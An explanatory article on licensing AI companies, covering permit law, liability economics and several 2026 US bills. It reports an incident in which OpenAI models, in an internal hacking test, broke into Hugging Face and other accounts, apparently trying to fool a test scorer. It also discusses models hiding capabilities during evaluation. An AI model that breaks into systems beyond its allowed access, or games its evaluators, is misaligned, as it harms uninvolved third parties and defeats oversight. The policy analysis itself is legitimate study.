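# State Licences for AI Companies: Conditions, Enforcement and the Rights of Third Parties

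## What a state licence for an AI company is

A state licence for AI, or operating licence, is official permission that a company must hold before it may do certain work, such as training an advanced model or releasing one to the public. States already license many activities that can hurt people who have no part in them, including nuclear power and space launch. People have disagreed about whether AI companies should also need licences since at least 2023, when the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed them for advanced models. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Some people want the state to give permission in advance. Others would have auditors check the companies and let officials stop a dangerous model in an emergency. A third group would leave companies free to act but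 hold them liable in court for the harm they cause.

### Prohibition, permission and conditions

To license an activity, a legislature forbids it to everyone, then empowers an official body, the licensing authority, to lift the ban for applicants who qualify. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. Its *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary grant of "permission to do something that would otherwise be statutorily prohibited". The definition also requires that a statute authorise the grant and that courts be able to review it. A grant that meets these conditions is a permit even if the agency calls it something else, such as a "conditional exemption".

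A licence usually comes with conditions, which are duties whose breach can lead to penalties, suspension or loss of the licence. An AI developer might have to guard a model against theft, for example, or test it for dangerous abilities at set points in training. The authority supervises the holder for as long as the licence lasts. In the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, "licensing" covers everything from granting a licence and setting its conditions to suspending and revoking it. The authority's other powers depend on its power to withdraw the licence, since an authority that could only grant licences would lose most of its influence over a company once it had granted one.

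A licensing law bars a company from acting until an official agrees, whereas ordinary law lets it act until someone shows that it broke a rule. Under a licensing law, delay therefore has the same effect as refusal for as long as it lasts. The legal scholar Richard Epstein called this arrangement an "enormous power in the state". Biber and Ruhl (2014) accepted that description as accurate in *The Permit Power Revisited*, even though they were answering his attack on the arrangement.

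The burden a licence places on a company depends on the kind of permit. An agency issues what ACUS calls a specific permit after studying an individual application and writing terms for that applicant. With a general permit, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the category may proceed, sometimes after giving notice. Permits can range from strict specific ones that come close to a ban to loose general ones that come close to no regulation. ACUS favours specific permits when an activity's effects are large or vary considerably from case to case, or when the agency needs to watch closely. Frontier AI seems to fit that description. But ACUS also counts a wish to encourage the activity as a reason for general permits, and most governments wish to encourage AI. The choice also affects outsiders, because general permits sometimes leave fewer opportunities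 for public comment and court review.

### Third parties and the Hugging Face incident

A third party here is anyone whom the licensed company's activity may harm, other than the company itself, its customers and the state. Unlike customers, who can read the terms of service and take their business elsewhere, a third party may have had no dealings with the company before the damage.

Hugging Face, which runs a large online repository of AI models and datasets, was in this position in July 2026. On 16 July it announced, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The system gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

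Five days later, OpenAI (2026) stated that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which the company had reduced the models' usual refusals. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI first said that the models had been trying to get the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that later studied the records, concluded that the models could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

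OpenAI was slow to notice that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. According to its August technical report, summarised in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 20 July. There had been earlier signs, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

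OpenAI found that, besides Hugging Face, the models had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used two of the accounts in the operation and only read the other two. Axios lists a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, among those affected. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the models reached was test solutions in five datasets.

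Hugging Face, the victim, did most of the repair work. It closed the flaw, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but advised users to change their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, tightened the controls on its research systems and offered Hugging Face's security staff access to its models for defence. Neither company's account mentions compensation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said there had been "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported his remark alongside the open question of liability.

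The interest at stake there was the security of computer systems and data. A licensing law might also protect other interests, most obviously life and health, followclosely by physical property, such as a plant damaged by an attack on its control system. A developer can infringe copyright even when nothing goes wrong, by copying works without permission during ordinary training. Trade secrets are hard to restore once disclosed. Privacy is at risk both when a developer collects personal information to train a model and when a model later reveals or steals such information.

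Lawmakers have to decide which of these interests count, and above what amount. Six members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan. The bill is aimed at catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident of certain kinds. "Property" includes intangible property but not a fall in the value of shares. Nothing in the two companies' accounts suggests a loss on that scale at Hugging Face. The bill would still require a developer to report losing control of a frontier model, whatever the damage, but a report to the government does not by itself give the victim anything.

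### Arrangements that resemble a licence

People often confuse licensing with other ways that governments and companies control AI. Two features usually distinguish a licence: the company needs an official's consent before it begins, and an official can later withdraw that consent. The terms used in statutes don't help much, because the Administrative Procedure Act counts even a "registration" as a licence.

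Ordinary registration only lets the state know which companies are active. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would keep a public list of them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the Act's sponsors. A developer that failed to register could face a penalty, but it could register by filing, without an official first judging the company safe.

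When testing is voluntary, the company decides what outsiders see. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, but Forlini notes that it limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warning signs of June. METR praised the arrangement as a precedent for independent investigation, though OpenAI could have chosen not to offer it.

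Certification is a statement by a competent body that a company or product meets a standard. The FRONTIER Act provides for something close to this. Private bodies called independent verifiers would assess whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A poor assessment would not in itself close a developer down. The verifiers themselves would need a true licence from the Under Secretary, who could revoke it if a verifier lost its independence from the AI industry.

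Under an emergency order system, unlike a licensing system, a company needs no permission to start, and the state steps in when danger appears. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to shut down or slow a model that the government judged too dangerous.

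Liability relies on the injured person to sue after the harm. A court can then award money for the loss, whereas a licensing authority can refuse permission before any loss occurs. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn has sections on developers' liability for harm to businesses and consumers, and on a federal right to bring such a claim. A state can have both licensing and liability, and whether a licence should weaken the right to sue is a separate question from whether to require one.

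### Licensing the company or the model

A company licence covers a firm's activities as a whole, while a model licence covers a single AI system. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for making the company, rather than the model, the main target of regulation. The paper discusses what should bring a developer under regulation and leaves open what the regulation should then require, from simple disclosure to the kind of oversight nuclear plants face, with operating licences for each site and continuous inspection. It does not argue for licences, but its reasoning also applies to their design.

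Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI resembles banking more than medicine. A medicine does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it, so it makes sense for a regulator to approve each product. A bank's services can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. In their view, some of the worst risks of frontier AI likewise come from the developer rather than the model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, or miss a saboteur on its own staff.

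A model licence also needs a rule for which models it covers, usually based on the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering. Its small version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold, although it beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Developers also keep altering their models, and it is hard to define in a statute when an altered model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating developers based on their spending. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

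They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such structures, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller firms, and they admit they have no very good answer for those models.

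The July incident mostly supports their view. Two models took part, and Forlini reports that about 700 agents, or running copies of the models, joined the attack. OpenAI failed at containment and monitoring, and a certificate of good behaviour for either model would not have fixed those failures. A model licence still has one advantage, because suspending it takes only one system out of use. Suspending a company licence could halt everything the firm does, including services its customers depend on, so an authority may hesitate to do it.

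Lawmakers can combine tests of the model with tests of the company. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and sets heavier duties according to a developer's revenue and spending on AI.

### Licensing training, internal use or release

The state must also choose the stage at which a company needs permission. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the development of a frontier model into assembling computing hardware, training and deployment, and notes that the state could license any or all of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, would hold a licence for its data centres, while OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The state could also issue a single licence with conditions for each stage. Smith warns against regulating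 deployment alone, because someone could steal a model during training.

Smith does not separately list internal use, the stage between training and release. Companies test their models and use them in their own research long before the public sees them. The FRONTIER Act bill does cover this stage, since it would allow emergency orders on development, deployment or internal use. Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a release licence that used the same definition would not cover even a test by an outside contractor.

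A licence for release alone would not have covered the Hugging Face incident either, because the harm came from an internal test, before the prototype that led the attack had been released. Smith mentions that a release licence could be refused unless the developer trained the model safely. That might have given an authority some leverage over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but none over the prototype, because OpenAI had no plan to release it and so would never have applied for a licence. To cover the test, the law would have had to require permission for training or internal use, or license the company and attach conditions to how it runs its experiments. Even then, the authority would have needed its own way to find out what was happening, since OpenAI did not know for a week.

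## The case for requiring permission before training or release

People who want AI companies to be licensed fear harms that later penalties cannot undo. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a fine or a court award cannot bring back the dead, and the damage might far exceed what the company owns. They want an official to examine the developer's precautions before the work starts, when a refusal can still prevent the harm.

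### Harm that comes before the law can act

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier models, opens with a drug disaster. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered the remaining 234 gallons. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The law gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended that to 180 days and required clinical trials.

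The FDA's inspectors could collect the bottles, but a model is a set of computer files. Anyone who steals or downloads its weights (the numbers from training that determine how it behaves) can copy them without limit. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) call this the proliferation problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They add that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting or noticing them, and that even a developer who knows about such an ability may be unable to stop users from exploiting it. They therefore want controls during development as well as at release and afterwards.

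The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave advocates a real example of harm before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited it on 3 September when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems.

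Sanders and Casar also argue that companies will not stop by themselves. Meta and OpenAI had each said that they would halt development if they could not make it safe, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The two lawmakers say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to act on these statements. That is the judgment of opponents, but the argument does not depend on the companies acting in bad faith. *Certified Safe* says competition pushes developers to skimp on safety, and a developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. A licensing law would restrain them all at once, at least within one country.

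### When regulation works better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared the threat of a lawsuit after harm with rules that apply beforehand as ways of making people take care. He named four considerations for choosing between them.

Two of the four considerations usually favour liability. A company tends to know more than an official about the risks of its activity and the cost of reducing them, so it often makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and pay if it chooses badly. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, because courts act only when someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including the careful ones.

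The other two favour regulation. A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. The company may also never be sued, if each victim loses too little to bother suing, if the harm takes years to appear, or if nobody can trace the harm to the company.

The main argument for AI licences is that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $3 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the precaution is well worth its price. But if the developer could pay at most $100 billion before running out of money, its expected liability is only 1% of that, or $1 billion. A developer that cared only about its own finances would therefore skip the precaution, leaving society $7 billion worse off on average.

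More generally, let *p* be the probability of harm, *H* its size, *A* the most the developer can pay and *c* the cost of the precaution. Society gains from the precaution when *pH* is greater than *c*, but the developer gains only when *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A* is greater than *c*. With the figures above, the threat of a lawsuit would give a developer enough reason to take the precaution only if it could pay more than $300 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth several times that, so for harm on this scale the argument applies much better to a start-up than to Google. For harm on the scale of human extinction, it applies to every developer, because none could pay and no courts would remain to award damages.

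The chance of escaping a lawsuit widens the gap. If victims had only a 50% chance of proving who had harmed them, the developer's expected liability would fall to $500 million, and the precaution would be worthwhile only for a developer able to pay $600 billion. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when it could not tell whose system had broken in.

The argument from knowledge is harder for advocates to make, because developers plainly know more about their models than officials do. *Certified Safe* presents approval as a remedy, since a company that wants permission has to produce evidence and give it to the regulator. The unexpected abilities that worry Anderljung and colleagues also reduce the developer's advantage, because the developer doesn't know about them in advance either. Administrative costs would be limited, because training a frontier model is so expensive that a regulator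 would have only a few to review.

Shavell concluded that the best answer often combines liability with regulation. But his argument is about regulation in general, and a licence is only one form of it. Congress could instead order every developer in the example to take the $3 billion precaution and fine any that didn't, whether or not harm followed. If inspectors always caught offenders, a fine slightly above $3 billion would be enough, and the developer could pay it. If they caught one offender in 50, the fine would have to exceed $150 billion, which is more than the developer has. A licence makes detection more likely because the developer must show the authority that it has taken the precaution. That advantage disappears if a developer trains a model in secret and never applies.

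### From Altman's testimony to the Senate framework

The idea gained wide public attention on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The agency would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence.

That summer, Anderljung and colleagues published a paper that put licensing forward as one option among several. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. The group thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough. They suggested that the government could instead empower an authority to find and punish developers that broke safety standards, or require a licence to release frontier models and potentially to develop them. They warned that heavy regulation could stifle innovation, and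 admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that combined licensing with liability, as Shavell's analysis would suggest. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, and people harmed by AI would be able to sue.

### Approval in stages

None of the 2023 proposals explained in much detail what an applicant would have to do. *Certified Safe* does, mostly by adapting the process the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new types of aircraft. The proposed process would begin when a developer planned to train a model with more computation than some large threshold.

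Before training, the developer would need a Training Authorization, which would describe the model, set a timetable and estimate how the model's abilities would grow. The regulator would also verify that the developer had put the agreed safety and security measures in place.

The regulator would then monitor the training. Meanwhile, it would list each requirement for lawful release in a "certification basis", and the developer would write a plan proposing experiments to show that the model met each one. One requirement might be that the model gives a novice no useful help in making a nerve agent. The experiment for this might compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine.

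After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results against the list. A model that met every requirement would receive a deployment card stating the conditions of lawful release and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

The regulator could therefore refuse permission before training and again before release. Refusal before training addresses accidents inside the company and theft. A regulator with this power could have inspected the barriers around OpenAI's test systems before OpenAI trained the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. It might still have missed the attack, which came from an experiment on finished models. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised use, including use inside the company, among the five main obstacles to its plan.

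The choice of the FAA as a model rests on an impressive safety record. American commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and the plan's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Since then, an airliner and an Army helicopter have collided near Washington, killing 67 people in January 2025. The count of two deaths also excludes foreign airlines, and therefore the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people in an aircraft type that the FAA had certified. Flying is still very safe, but that is due to pilot training, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation as well as the approval of designs, and AI has little comparable to those other safeguards.

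### Licences for training, computing power and applications

A developer that never applies is a problem for any licensing system. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, tries to deal with it by licensing the suppliers of computing power as well. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for developers that want to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that became too dangerous.
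- A compute licence, for data centres and cloud providers that run at more than 10^17 operations per second. Holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
- An application licence, for developers that build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

A data centre running exactly at the threshold of 10^17 operations per second would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. One ten times as fast would need about four months. The compute licence would therefore cover sites too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, which would make it harder for a developer to avoid notice by dividing the work among several of them. But about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, at their theoretical top speed, reach 10^17 operations per second,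 so universities and ordinary businesses with no plans to train frontier models would need licences too.

ControlAI would also ban models of any size that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, break out of their assigned environment, or improve or develop other AI systems. The leading developers already routinely use their models in their own AI research, and the last ban would stop this work if read strictly. Anyone building a system would also first need a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities.

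### The bills in Congress

Congress has bills that make very different demands. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the more modest one, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Anyone who used more than 10^26 operations to develop a system would have to take part and, on request, hand over the materials the programme needed, which could include the code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a system without meeting these duties.

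The bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet. The programme would test for several dangers, including loss of control and use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and give the developer a report. A developer that had cooperated fully could release its model even if the report was alarming. The bill also does not state whether the developer must wait for the results. The scheme only weakly fits the definition of a licence used so far, because the state could block a developer that refused to take part but would not judge whether the model was safe enough.

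The bill's ban on release would not cover internal tests, because it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The duty to take part might start earlier, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to begin a training run.

Hawley and Blumenthal see testing partly as a way to find out what a stronger law should contain. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would draw on the test results to make recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

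Sanders and Casar do not want to wait for those results, and on 23 September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House). It would prohibit superintelligence permanently, so no official could license it. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, probably exceeded that threshold. After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

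Press reports describe this charter system differently. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) calls it in effect a permitting process. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says firms would submit plans before development and need final approval before public release. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions approval only before release.

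These accounts are compatible if the charter is a company licence and the final approval is a model licence. "Permit" is then a fair word for both, because a company would need an official's consent to enter the business and again to release each model. The word fits the training plans less well, because submitting a plan is only a filing unless the department can reject it. If it cannot, a company with a charter could train any model except the banned kinds and would need further consent only to release it.

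The bill would leave much of this to the new department. Wilkins reports that the department's secretary could change the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology developed, whereas under S. 2938 the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, promise "clear rules and model review processes" in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, but do not set out the requirements a model would have to meet.

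The ban's scope is uncertain. In that summary, superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that on the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If Brockman is right, the ban might cover a product already on sale. Roll Call adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, which, read literally, could include any model that can bluff in a card game.

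Some people inside the industry support the bill. According to Cappelletti, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, told reporters that the most likely result of the current course was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Casar told Roll Call that others object to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but the domestic pause would begin immediately. A bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

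Cappelletti thought the American bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats then won a majority in the November elections, though Wilkins thought it unclear whether the party's moderates would support the bill. Both this bill and S. 2938 lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Representative Pramila Jayapal wants far more companies to need permission. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal describes a framework under which every AI company, whatever the size of its models, would need a federal charter. It would combine continuous supervision, as for national banks, with the testing before release that the government requires for nuclear materials. The charter would also deal with surveillance, monopoly, workers' rights and chatbots that harm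 children. A court could at least partly compensate most of these harms, and many companies that cause them could afford to pay. The argument from irreversible catastrophe therefore supports a charter for every AI company much less than it supports a licence for a few frontier developers. Jayapal relies instead on the claim that AI's harms have common causes in the industry's structure and its pursuit of profit.

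### Telling a safe model from an unsafe one

A licence based on safety is only as good as the authority's ability to recognise a safe model, and this is the weakest part of the case. *Certified Safe* names five main obstacles, two of which are writing a complete and specific list of what a model must satisfy before release and designing experiments that reliably show whether it does. Engineers know many of the ways a wing can fail and can bend one until it breaks, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, which people may use for almost anything.

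A model may also react to the test itself, as OpenAI's models did in July when they tried to find a way to fool the scorer. The U.S. Senate bill's definition of "scheming behavior" includes a system hiding its true capabilities. A model that successfully hid a dangerous ability would pass, and its licence might make customers less careful with it. A correct result can also become out of date. Anderljung and colleagues point out that new techniques can make a model more capable after release, and they recommend repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information appears.

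Advocates can reply that uncertainty about whether a model is safe is a reason to refuse permission. Under ControlAI's plan, a developer would need a good safety case to proceed, so the authority would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. This protects the public if officials can tell a good safety case from a bad one. But if nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a very capable model, the licence requirement is in effect a ban on such models. Supporters of a pause would accept that result, but it would be unacceptable to anyone who wanted licensing to let development continue safely.

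A review can also be worth requiring even if it often fails to prevent harm. The model in the earlier example carried $10 billion of expected harm. Suppose a review costs $3 billion, including the cost of delay, and has a 40% chance of preventing that harm. It would avert $4 billion of expected harm, which is more than it costs. With a 20% chance, it would avert only $2 billion and would not be worth its cost. An imperfect licence could therefore be justified, but nobody has reliable figures for how well such reviews would work, so the example does not show that any present proposal is justified.

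*Certified Safe* treats better tests as urgent preparation for a licensing system. It recommends that agencies, companies and researchers improve their evaluation methods and that policymakers begin to define when a model is ready for release. S. 2938 also puts testing first and leaves a decision on licences until later. But developers can keep training and releasing more capable models during the wait, which is why Sanders and Casar would impose a pause while officials write the rules.

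An authority could start by checking whether a developer guards its weights, isolates its test systems from the internet and responds to its own alarms. Inspectors can already do this without a theory of how a model thinks. For example, an inspector could have asked what OpenAI did about the alert it received in June. A training licence based on such checks would require much less scientific knowledge than a release licence, which depends on judging how a model will behave when millions of people use it.

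## The case for audits and emergency stop orders instead of a licence

An inspector can examine a developer's security without having the power to forbid its work. Some members of the U.S. Congress would base the law on such inspections. Companies could train and release models without permission, but they would have to publish safety plans and open their records to outside auditors. If a model proved dangerous, the state could order the company to stop using it. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose main sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

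### Reasons to let developers start without permission

A licence makes every developer wait, including those whose models are harmless. Suppose officials review 20 new models a year, spend 60 days on each, and find one that they ought to stop. The other 19 lose a total of 1,140 days. A stop order would not delay those 19, provided that officials picked the right model. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports AI safety laws, argues that the power to stop a model speeds the industry up. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Beall says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office. Beall expects developers that can reliably shut down their systems to win customers that their competitors can't.

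Stop orders also give officials less discretion than licences do. A licensing authority can sit on an application or demand something unrelated as a condition of approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who stopped a model would have to name the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reason to worry about arbitrary treatment. When it published its own policy proposals in June 2026, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

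The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Nobody can yet prove that a very capable model is safe, or reliably prove that one is dangerous. A law that requires proof of safety will therefore hold back many harmless models, while a law that requires proof of danger will let some dangerous ones through. Requiring the state to prove danger makes sense if most models are harmless and officials can stop the exceptions in time. It makes much less sense for harms that are sudden or permanent, such as an epidemic or the theft of a model's weights.

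### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act gives developers more duties as they grow. The revenue and spending figures below cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
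| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verifier |

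Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. The safety framework must explain how the developer recognises a dangerous ability and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

A large developer must register before it develops or operates a frontier model, but registering requires only a fee and a statement of its owners, offices and contacts.

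The yearly auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The verifier can see unredacted records and must report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will carry out any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate.

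No provision plainly requires the developer to carry out the recommendations. The developer could face a penalty for denying the verifier access or for failing to respond, but the bill does not list leaving a known weakness in place as a punishable violation. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a list of rules about verifiers and may apply only to them.

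The FRONTIER Act therefore licenses verifiers rather than developers. An applicant must submit its methods for approval and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified fall short, unless it had pointed out the failing and the developer ignored adequate advice. This suits a government with few experts of its own, since officials would judge a handful of testing organisations rather than every new model. Revoking a verifier's licence also does not take a product away from millions of users. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, and the yearly auditors would not need a licence.

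The system gives the least scrutiny to some of the developers that most need it. A start-up could train a frontier model without spending $10 billion in three years, and would then need no verifier. Shavell's analysis suggests that such a company will take too little care, because it could not pay for a disaster. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to build.

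### From the alarm to the courtroom

Emergency orders could apply to any frontier developer, whatever its size. The bill sets out the procedure in some detail:

1. **The alarm.** A verifier that finds a model's safeguards inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without hearing from a verifier.
2. **The provisional order.** After a preliminary determination, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model. The developer first gets notice, a hearing of its views and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days.
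3. **The hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a formal hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. **The final order.** The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one by making a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
5. **The court.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

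The state carries the burden of proof at the hearing, but the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. The developer has a harder task in court, because the judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The developer also can't go to court before there is a final order, except to argue that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A provisional order that the Secretary let expire could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days without a court ever reviewing the evidence.

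The deadlines put pressure on the Secretary too. If a developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order. A Secretary who missed that deadline could not impose another provisional order on the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

An order could restrict a model's use without shutting it down, for example by barring one group of customers or by allowing use only with certain safeguards. A developer under such an order would be in much the same position as one with a conditional licence, except that the restrictions would lapse unless the Secretary justified them again.

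The procedure also has gaps. A developer can publish its report on a new model on the day of release, so officials may have no time to read it beforehand. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but it would not clearly bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was acting independently of them. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies from improvised orders, but if the Secretary of Commerce failed to act, no other federal official could step in on that ground.

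### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses the more basic problem that a company may be unable to shut down its own model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to maintain the means to cut off a particular user or stop a model altogether. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology.

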